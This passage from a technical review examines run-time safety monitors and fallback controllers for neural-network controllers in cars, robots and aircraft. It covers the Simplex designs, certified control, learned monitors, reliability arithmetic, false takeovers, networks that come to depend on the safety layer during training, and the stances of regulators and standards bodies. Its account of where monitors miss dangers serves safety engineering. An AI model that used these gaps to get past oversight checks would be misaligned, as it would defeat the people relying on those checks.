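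Under these conditions, the safety layer still protects the car if only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex, because the safety layer might register an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection is wrong, since the car could drift into oncoming traffic anyway. They compare assuming that lane detection works to assuming that the brakes work.

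Their formulas show how much risk the connection adds. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault spreads directly to the planner, f₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault spreads to the safety layer. If both functions are faulty, the probability that the planner fails is

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex
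- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it is marginal only if f₃ is small.

Their definition of independence also allows two functions to share a source of faults, as long as there is no path between them. In their test car, a single end-to-end driving model produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or fog could spoil both at once, and the guarantee does not cover that combination.

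The safety layer they tested brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and does not respond to anything further to the side. They ran the car in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each set-up ten times with an obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with one in an adjacent lane.

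| Set-up | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information made the car much more useful without causing a collision in the tests. However, the tests assumed correct lane detection, so they didn't cover detection errors, the one case where the new design is weaker.

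Synergistic Simplex also has a connection from the safety layer back to the planner. When the safety layer rejects a command, it sends the planner the constraint that the command broke and requests a new command. It accepts the new command only after checking it, so this connection doesn't weaken the guarantee. The driving model in CARLA couldn't accept such constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested this part in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. They have not yet tested both connections in one vehicle.

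### Making the learned system supply the evidence

Certified Control, the architecture that Jackson and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. With each proposed action, the uncertified software must send the monitor a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action to be safe, so the monitor doesn't have to interpret the scene itself. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the uncertified software can choose which ones to send but can't invent or alter them.

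For example, suppose the car proposes to drive straight on in falling snow. A lidar point at 50 m is direct evidence that nothing blocked the beam for 50 m. The uncertified software removes the points it attributes to snowflakes and sends the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the path ahead.
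- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

If a large obstacle stood within the stopping distance, some beams would hit it and record points there. The uncertified software would have to either include those points, which would fail the distance check, or leave them out, which would create a gap. Any obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps therefore causes a rejection. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks. They also used an automatic theorem prover to check the geometric argument behind the checks for rows of up to 99 points.

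A test of the system used a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. The filter was then altered so that it also removed thin obstacles, with plastic cables standing in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificates.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the software that produced the certificates had 2,162. Only 98 of those were written for the purpose, and the rest belonged to two general-purpose libraries. But a conventional monitor that filtered snow itself would need similar libraries, and someone would have to verify them. The lidar experiment did not include the electronic signatures, which were timed in a separate test. Signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 ms with a simple shared-secret method and about half a second with the widely used RSA method.

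The certificate can't contain information the sensors never recorded, so the theorem of Wan and colleagues still applies. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. It can also miss a tall, thin pole. The gaps between lidar beams also widen with distance. Scan lines 1° apart are separated by 0.68 m at 38.7 m, so a fast car could not rule out a low obstacle at its stopping distance.

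Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a social convention. The certificate contains a signed camera image and the proposed lane lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several faulty detections, but it also rejected certificates when traffic hid the markings or the paint had faded. Another version uses lidar to check that the lines lie on the ground, because bright reflections along a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking. However, the monitor accepts the position of the ground from the uncertified software without proof.

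The car stops when a certificate is missing or poor, even if the road is clear, so a bug in the uncertified software causes false takeovers. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable for a car, but admit that it becomes a problem where interventions are risky. Their method also requires a driving system that can justify its actions with specific evidence, and a single network that turns images directly into steering commands may be unable to do that.

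### Learned and statistical monitors

Another option is to use a learned monitor. Much of the research on learned monitors concerns out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that differ from a network's training data. Some compress an image, reconstruct it and measure the error, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. Others compare the activity inside the network with patterns recorded during training, or look for low confidence in its output.

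Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones, so a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can miss dangerous ones. When they wrote, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was right about 91% of the time on test images assumed to resemble its training data. Under that assumption, even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not flag the other 9%. Confidence scores are also unreliable because networks often give wrong answers high scores.

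These detectors have no general guarantee of catching a given share of errors. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results and inconsistent test methods across the field. In an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, several methods that had looked good in their original papers performed poorly. In theory, an accurate estimate of the network's uncertainty would be enough to build a good monitor. But the methods that provably give an accurate estimate are too slow for real-time use, and the faster approximations are either still too slow or too unreliable.

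Monitors can also learn to recognise failure directly. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens system of the same name that uses a robot's cameras to estimate which stage of a task the robot has reached, whether something has gone wrong, and whether the task is finished. The system learned first from 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then from a much smaller set of labelled ones.

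Ajith and colleagues tested it in 40 trials on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a tote. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures (a failure might be a slipped grasp, for example). The robot recovered from 13 of those 15 and completed 35 of the 40 trials. In 40 simulated trials of a tool-sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures. The monitor never triggered a recovery without cause in either test. Each assessment took about 0.2 s.

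Detecting 15 of 18 failures is useful for a packing robot, where a missed failure may mean only a dropped reel, but it is weak evidence for a safety case. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from 59% to 96%. The rate also applies only to the kinds of failure that occurred in the test.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but not about missed dangers. The method starts with a learned function B that should be at least 1 in every unsafe state and should never rise on average as the system runs. If both conditions hold, a system that starts at B = 0.04 has at most a 4% chance of ever becoming unsafe. But because B was learned from data, the second condition may be false, or may become false when the machine or its surroundings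 change.

The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise, starting with a stake of 1 and never going into debt. If B never rises on average, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, so the chance that a run ever triggers a false alarm is at most 5%.

This argument does not limit the number of missed dangers. The betting rules cap each bet so that the stake can't become negative, and while B rises steadily, the stake can't grow faster than B. If B rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 as the machine reaches its safety limit, the stake grows at most tenfold, and no alarm sounds. Cao and colleagues say that their monitor checks for evidence against the learned function and does not predict whether the machine is about to become unsafe.

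One test of the monitor used a robot arm controlled by a learned model that turns images and instructions into movements. The faults introduced included rotating the movement commands and pushing the hand with a constant force. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 19. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 time steps, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm.

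This result comes from using a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although no run without a fault actually raised an alarm. With the ordinary threshold, 40 of the 180 runs ended outside the workspace.

RoboMonitor missed three of 18 dangerous situations, and detection rates like these are far from what the highest assurance levels require. Suppose a network commanded something catastrophic once in 1,000 flight hours. To meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the monitor could miss at most one in a million of these commands. To demonstrate that by testing, with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test the monitor in about three million independent dangerous situations without a miss.

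Conventional software has no such test record either. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues think that conventional software can still reach ultra-high reliability because it has a specification. They think learned models are unlikely to reach it because their failures are too easy to find. A learned monitor in a level A safety layer would have to meet the standard that the original network could not meet.

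A learned monitor can still be useful outside the certified part if it can only trigger the fallback earlier than the certified monitor would. It can then cause false takeovers, but it cannot let through a command that the certified monitor would block. The same is true of any network output that only narrows the certified set. Synergistic Simplex instead uses learned information to decide that the car need not brake, so it must also assume that the lane detector is right.

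## How reliable must the network itself be?

The argument's four premises imply that a bad network can reduce performance but never safety. This assumes that the safety layer never fails, but a real one sometimes will, for instance when a sensor misreads at the wrong moment. The consequences then depend on how often the network needs correcting.

### Demands and misses

A demand is an occasion on which the network would cause an accident unless the safety layer stepped in. If the network creates demands at a rate r, and the layer fails on a share q of them, accidents happen at the rate r × q. The earlier limit of one miss in a million, for a network that errs dangerously once in 1,000 hours, comes from comparing this product with the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours:

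10⁻³ × q ≤ 10⁻⁹, so q ≤ 10⁻⁶.

The limit applies to the whole safety layer, not only to the monitor. If the layer fails on each demand with probability q, the probability that it handles n independent demands without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, this probability must be no more than 1%, which requires about 4.6/q test demands, or 4.6 million here. If the layer fails once during the test, the required number rises to about 6.6 million.

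| Dangerous errors by the network | Share of demands the safety layer may miss | Failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 100 million | 460 million |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 100 | 459 |

So the network's quality does affect safety, or at least what an applicant has to prove about the safety layer. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think random testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. With a safety layer of that quality, the network must err dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 460,000 hours without a dangerous error, or about a year and a half for 100 aircraft each flying 3,000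 hours a year. The claims about the network and the safety layer then each have a 1% chance of being wrong, so confidence in their product is only 98%.

This arithmetic relies on independence in two places. The demands in the test must be independent of one another and as varied as those in service, because engineers learn little more from a million near-copies of the same dive than from one. Multiplying r by a separately measured q is also valid only if the safety layer handles this network's errors as well as it handled the errors in the test.

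### Better training, worse monitoring

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the second assumption in the CARLA driving simulator. One neural network did all the driving, and they saved a copy at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to track objects ahead and braked when the car got too close to one.

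Each copy drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, continuing in each until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This gave them the share of crashes that the monitor could prevent, which they call "coverage". ASTM uses that word differently. The table shows the results for the lightest traffic.

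| Stage of training | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

The fifth copy was by far the safest driver on its own, but with the monitor it did slightly worse than the second. The reversal was clearer with twice as many vehicles on the road, where the fifth copy crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it. An engineer who measured the monitor's performance with the second copy and assumed it would be the same with the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all traffic levels. The actual rate was 0.174.

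Part of the explanation is that training removed errors the monitor could also have caught and left the harder ones. That alone would lower the monitor's success rate without making the car less safe. But crashes became more frequent, so the later copy must also have made more errors that the monitor couldn't handle.

Terrosi and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to real cars. Even the best copy crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor, and they aimed only to show that the effect exists. They still firmly conclude that assessing controller and monitor separately is an "illusory" solution, and that developers must assess the two together after every change to the network.

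This is consistent with the separation theorem, which lets an operator replace the network freely, because the theorem assumes a limit on the gate's errors that holds whatever the network has done so far. No such limit was known for the lidar monitor, only its average success rate on one particular network's errors, and that average changes with the network.

### The probability that a monitor is perfect

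Littlewood and Rushby had already met the same problem in systems with two protective channels. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both can fail together more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying the rates, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of demands, where each channel independently fails one time in ten. Each still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on one in 10,000.

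Their alternative applies when one channel is much simpler than the other. The example that prompted it was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The hard-wired backup was simple enough that such a claim was at least conceivable. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates, and they work with the probability p_B that the simple channel B is imperfect. The complex channel A fails on a random demand with probability p_A. The argument is short:

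1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, so it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Assessors don't have to assume that the channels fail independently, but some dependence remains in their beliefs about the channels, because a failure of A during testing might make them suspect the requirements that both share. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance C for such common causes. With values they find plausible, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, half of which comes from C.

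For a monitored system that operates continuously, the corresponding bound is a rate:

rate of undetected dangerous failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1.

F_A is the failure rate of the monitored component, P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ accounts for parts the two share, such as a sensor. Imperfection probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ have been regarded as credible for thoroughly verified software. At 10⁻⁴, and with M₁ negligible, the limit for the network is again one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If a shared sensor misleads both components once in ten million hours, the bound can't fall below 10⁻⁷ per hour, however good the network is.

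The advantage over testing is that P_B1 doesn't depend on which errors the network makes, since the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses all of them. A new version of the network changes only F_A. But the monitor has to be plausibly perfect, and a single failure in its final testing invalidates the claim. The lidar monitor doesn't qualify, because it missed about a quarter of the crashes at best.

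A perfect monitor can also check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby count a monitor as perfect if it always detects the property its designers specified. How well that property matches the real danger can vary from one demand to the next, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability. The effect that Terrosi and colleagues found can reappear here. In the monitored systems that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, the monitor only raises an alarm, and some larger system has to respond. To use Littlewood and Rushby's bound for run-time assurance, an applicant would also have to claim possible perfection for the fallback controller and the switch.

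### When the safety layer acts without cause

An accident through a missed failure needs two things to go wrong, the network and the monitor. A false takeover needs only one. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for false alarms is accordingly

false-alarm rate ≤ M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2,

where P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, F_B2 is the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises false alarms, and M₂ again covers shared parts. The network's failure rate doesn't appear, so a better network is no help. If a false alarm could do serious harm, the monitor needs a much stronger claim to perfection, with P_B2 around 10⁻⁶. Failure-free testing that supports a value of about 10⁻³ for F_B2 could relax this to about 10⁻³.

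American Airlines Flight 903 illustrates the danger of a badly specified monitor. On 12 May 1997, the aircraft, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. Its software treated roll-rate readings above 40 degrees per second as implausible and took them as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but high roll rates were a poor indicator of a broken bus.

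A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as a frequent event in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. Their simulation left out this kind of accident, so the monitor could only improve safety in the simulation. It raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps that called for no alert. At ten steps a second, that averages one false alert every 10 to 25 seconds, which is too often for passengers to accept, although the alerts probably come in clusters.

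A false takeover can also end the mission. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) considers a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute. The autopilot never regains control after that.

Frequent false takeovers also give operators a reason to switch the monitor off. Suppose real demands come once in 1,000 hours and false takeovers once in ten. The crew then sees 100 needless interventions for every useful one. If they disable the monitor for 1% of the flying time, accidents happen at a rate of at least 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the target, however well the monitor works when it is on.

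### Setting the threshold

ASTM recommends that designers write an acceptable false-alarm rate into the system's specification and choose the trigger threshold to meet it. Setting the threshold to trigger later reduces false takeovers but leaves less time to recover when a takeover is needed. Designers can also adjust the confirmation time, which is how long a reading must stay beyond the threshold before the monitor acts.

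In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the monitor checks the distance every 50 ms. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 falsely shows the wall to be close. A monitor that acted on single readings would brake unnecessarily about every 50 seconds. If it waited for three such readings in a row, and the errors were independent, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 14,000 hours. Waiting adds 0.1 s, which raises the threshold at 20 m/s from 38.7 m to about 41.5 m. A faulty reading during a real approach could also restart the count, so the designer has to allow for that delay too. If the errors are not independent, perhaps because spray stays on the sensor for several seconds, waiting prevents much less of this unnecessary braking.

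Aircraft manufacturers face this choice even with conventional control software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of monitors for the flight control laws of large aircraft, and the final report, Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024), proposes 24 monitoring functions. Some check limits such as bank angle, some check whether the aircraft responds in the right direction, and some compare commands with those of a second, independently designed control law. An odd movement of the aircraft may come from a software error, a normal manoeuvre or a gust, so Liebherr-Aerospace planned two sets of simulations. One injected failures to test whether the monitors detected them. The other had no software failures but included conditions such as abrupt avoidance manoeuvres, turbulence and icing, to test that the monitors did not trigger.

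Lazarus and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to decide when the drone should open its parachute. The penalty is 1 for leaving the permitted area and α for opening the parachute, which discourages false takeovers. If the decision is made only once, the best policy is to open the parachute when the probability of leaving exceeds α. With α = 0.01, the designer accepts up to a 1% risk of leaving the area to keep the drone flying. That might be reasonable over empty fields, but it is far from a target of one in a billion. They restrict the learned rule to a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as velocity, wind and the distance to the boundary, so that engineers can verify it. In their experiments, it consistently did better than a hand-designed rule.

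Attempts to suppress false alarms can make a monitor miss a real problem. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

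### Training the network to need less help

A network that makes fewer dangerous errors places fewer demands on the fallback, even if the threshold stays the same. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the network during each takeover. While the fallback controls the machine, the network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. Software simulates each command one step ahead and gives a large penalty to any that would take the machine out of the recoverable set. The learning algorithm updates the network after every step. The network gets control back once the machine is well clear of the threshold, or once a simulation predicts no new takeover in the near future.

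Their main test was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs the fallback took over 456 times, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. They then tested successive versions of the network from the same 1,000 starting points. The original triggered the takeover condition in 100 runs and the final version in eight, while the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training improved the network much less, presumably because the takeovers concentrate the learning on situations the rover actually gets into. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar ground.

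The second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. An overdose can't be taken back, so the fallback can only turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback had to take over in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates the network needed no takeovers.

Retraining in service complicates the safety case. The eight remaining rover failures may be harder for a monitor to handle, as in the driving simulations, and assessors have no fixed version to measure when the network changes after every takeover.

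A safety layer used during training can also lead the network to learn that a dangerous command was a good one, because the fallback replaced the command and all went well. One alternative is to train the network on the fallback's command instead, but a network that learns only from safe commands gets no information about which commands to avoid. Phan and colleagues tested this alternative on networks that balance a pendulum, using two learning algorithms. The networks trained on the replacement commands gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with the dangerous commands kept as penalised examples gave none.

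Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues studied this dependence on a larger scale in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 networks on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, repeating each set-up with ten random seeds. They then tested every network 100 times with the safety layer on and 100 times with it off. The table gives docking success rates for one learning algorithm and a safety layer that simulates the fallback before each decision.

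| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with layer on | Success with layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum networks succeeded every time, with or without the layer. Hamilton and colleagues therefore conclude that networks sometimes become dependent on the layer, and the random seed often determined whether they did. A penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Switches that intervened at the last moment harmed learning less than safety filters did, which Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the network exploring a wider range of situations.

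Across all the experiments, the most consistent method was to train without a safety layer and penalise each violation. That works in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. For training on a real machine, the paper recommends a safety layer with a penalty.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its networks output both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the experimenters removed the safety layer and its penalty, the average wait on three simulated machines fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and two of the machines also strayed further from their targets. But because the experimenters removed both together, the benefit may have come mainly from the penalty.

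A proof about the safety layer still holds when the network depends on that layer, but the dependence increases the number of demands on the layer and can mislead a developer who tests only with it on. A developer who saw only the 92% success rate in two-dimensional docking would not know that the network fails two times in three on its own. F_A has to be estimated from tests that record what the network would have done without the layer.

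### A black box, or partial credit?

Lazarus and colleagues treat the autopilot as an unpredictable black box. This is the natural position for anyone who relies on the separation theorem, because the proof doesn't use evidence about the network. Gathering that evidence costs money and slows down updates without strengthening the guarantee.

Others want the network's quality to count. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that their bound provides a formal basis for the aviation rule that pairs a level C component with a level A monitor. On large aircraft, level C usually goes with functions that may fail up to about once in 100,000 hours, which is roughly the rate a network would need beside a safety layer with a failure or imperfection probability of 10⁻⁴. But the level only describes how carefully developers worked. Decades of service support the inference that carefully developed conventional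 software rarely fails, and learned controllers have no comparable record.

Bensalem and colleagues consider it mandatory to understand how safe the learned component is, and propose analysing the whole system first and then the component. European regulators also ask for assurance of the learning process. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a learned model could ever be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. If they are right, any credit for the network would have to take the form of a failure rate, which developers would have to show again for each new version.

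ASTM allows for both positions, offering run-time assurance either as an alternative to design-time assurance or in combination with it. Its advice not to use a monitor as a substitute for good design points towards the combination. So does the effect of a less reliable network on the safety layer. A developer who lets the network's error rate rise from one per 100,000 hours to one per 1,000 hours must build a safety layer that is 100 times more reliable to compensate, and must prove that it is that reliable.

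Treating the network as a black box is sound if the safety layer has a proof that covers every condition the machine will meet. If the evidence for the safety layer is a measured success rate, the safety case also depends on the network, even if the applicant doesn't say so. Most applicants will have a proof that rests on assumptions about brakes, sensors and weather. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and then only the network's own reliability can prevent an accident.

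## What do regulators and standards accept?

Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets a certified monitor replace all the evidence about a network in its published plans and guidance. EASA would let a monitor make up for some missing evidence, while the FAA lists run-time assurance among its research topics. ASTM goes furthest by offering run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the network during development, but its standard is voluntary and ASTM cannot approve aircraft.

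### The binding US rules and the FAA's plans

The binding US rules for aircraft systems largely let the applicant choose the method. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) describes these rules as performance-based, meaning the applicant must show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects the rules to work for "learned" AI, its term for networks that stay fixed in service. But it considers its existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for these networks, mainly because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

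These rules require evidence that the network will not cause a hazard and that it does its job, and a safety layer can provide only the first. A learned autopilot could stay inside every limit the monitor enforces and still fail to comply because it flew to the wrong airport. Even with a perfect safety layer, certification would therefore still require some evidence of the network's performance, although that evidence could presumably be less rigorous if poor performance were no longer dangerous.

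For now the FAA settles the details one project at a time, in documents called issue papers. Collins went through this process with its small network that recommends cruising altitudes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company began with a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results. All of this is evidence about the network itself. The pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so the case gives little indication of what the FAA would accept from a network that moves control surfaces while a certified monitor checks it.

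The FAA mentions run-time assurance in the roadmap as one of several areas where research would be informative. It describes the technique as watching a system's output and keeping it below a preset threshold, which is narrower than ASTM's architecture, and lists three questions that researchers must answer:

- Was the evaluation model designed correctly?
- If the secondary system can guarantee safe performance, why is it the backup instead of the primary system?
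- How much confidence is there that the secondary system can guarantee this?

The first and third questions concern the physical model and the proof about the fallback, where most of the difficulty lies. The second is easy to answer in many designs, because a fallback that only brakes will keep a car safe but can't drive it to its destination. It is still a fair question for an applicant whose fallback flies nearly as well as the network.

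Two other positions in the roadmap make a safety layer less useful in practice. The FAA expects developers to assure the safety of every new version of a learned network, but the separation theorem would let an operator replace the network without changing the safety layer. The FAA does want methods for revisions to be "sufficient and proportional", so an applicant could argue that an unchanged safety layer justifies a light review. The FAA also gives lower priority to networks that keep learning in service, and in 2024 it expected them to stay in research for more than three years. One of the worked examples in ASTM's standard is an adaptive neural network flight controller, so the standard covers a kind of system the FAA is not yet ready to assess.

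For small drones, the FAA thinks level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. A safety layer inherits the level of the function it protects, so its developers would then need to meet only level D, not level A. The FAA also recommends gaining experience on small drones and experimental aircraft before using similar technology on scheduled passenger flights.

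In its roadmap, the FAA planned to publish position papers on particular uses of machine learning in the first quarter of 2026, but set no date for the advisory circulars that would turn stable policy into general guidance. It thought that internationally harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. A study of run-time monitoring was due at the end of 2025, though it was about using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, to monitor how well the AI performs.

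### The standing of ASTM's standard

ASTM approved the current edition of F3269 in July 2021 and published it that November. The title of the only other edition, issued in 2017, limited the standard to the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general. The working group still wrote the 2021 edition mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and ASTM says only that it "may be applicable" to aspects of crewed ones.

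To comply with F3269, a developer derives requirements for the safety layer from the standard, adds them to the specification of the whole aircraft or system, and then verifies and validates them like any other requirements. This produces evidence that the safety layer meets its specification. An authority still has to decide whether the evidence is enough to approve the aircraft.

ASTM acknowledges that when its committee wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. The committee "anticipated" that the standard would provide a way to accept such functions, but this was a hope about what authorities would do.

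In aviation, ASTM requires the least evidence about the network. A developer who uses run-time assurance as a full alternative to conventional assurance needs conventional assurance evidence only for the safety layer, not the network.

### What FAA-sponsored research concludes

Two recent reports come from research that the FAA sponsored. They may influence later policy but are not policy themselves.

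*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The researchers assessed run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how to respond if something goes wrong) as ways to reduce the risks of machine learning. They concluded that safe use in critical systems would require significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes, and they recommended new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. So they regard monitoring as a promising part of the solution, but not one that already lets an applicant avoid assuring the network.

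The second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), covers a function at the highest assurance level. The hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. It is meant for emergencies such as the Helios Airways flight of August 2005, whose pilots became incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway. Neural networks use the images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the flight management system and autopilot use these estimates to steer.

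Paul and colleagues, who work for GE companies, build their safety argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving unconventional software:

- Intent: the developers have correctly defined what the system should do.
- Correctness: the system does what they defined, in all the conditions they can foresee.
- Innocuity: anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety.

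A monitor would contribute mainly to innocuity, because it can limit the effects of behaviour that nobody specified. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, so this contribution could be substantial.

Paul and colleagues still require evidence about the network itself. Their arguments have to connect its accuracy, its robustness and the data used to train and test it with the hazards to the whole aircraft. They say that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient, so evidence about its surroundings is needed too. Their case is also hard for a simple monitor because the network's task is perception. To check the steering, a monitor would need an independent estimate of the aircraft's position on the runway. Comparing the three cameras could expose a fault in one of them, but fog would affect them all.

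Paul and colleagues assumed the "level A" in the title to test their arguments thoroughly. It doesn't mean that the FAA is about to approve such a system. When they scored four possible subjects for the study, they gave safety criticality a weight of 1 and the complexity of the AI a weight of 9.

### The military airworthiness criteria

The US military judges aircraft against its own handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) works out which of the handbook's criteria a neural network controller could meet with the help of a safety filter. It is the most detailed study available of how such a filter helps with certification.

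They start from the reasoning implicit in the handbook. Let C stand for the properties that engineers must verify for the controller, V for those of the vehicle, and P for the safety of the aircraft. The ordinary argument is

C and V, therefore P.

With a safety layer, whose own verified properties are R, it becomes

C′ and R and V′, therefore P.

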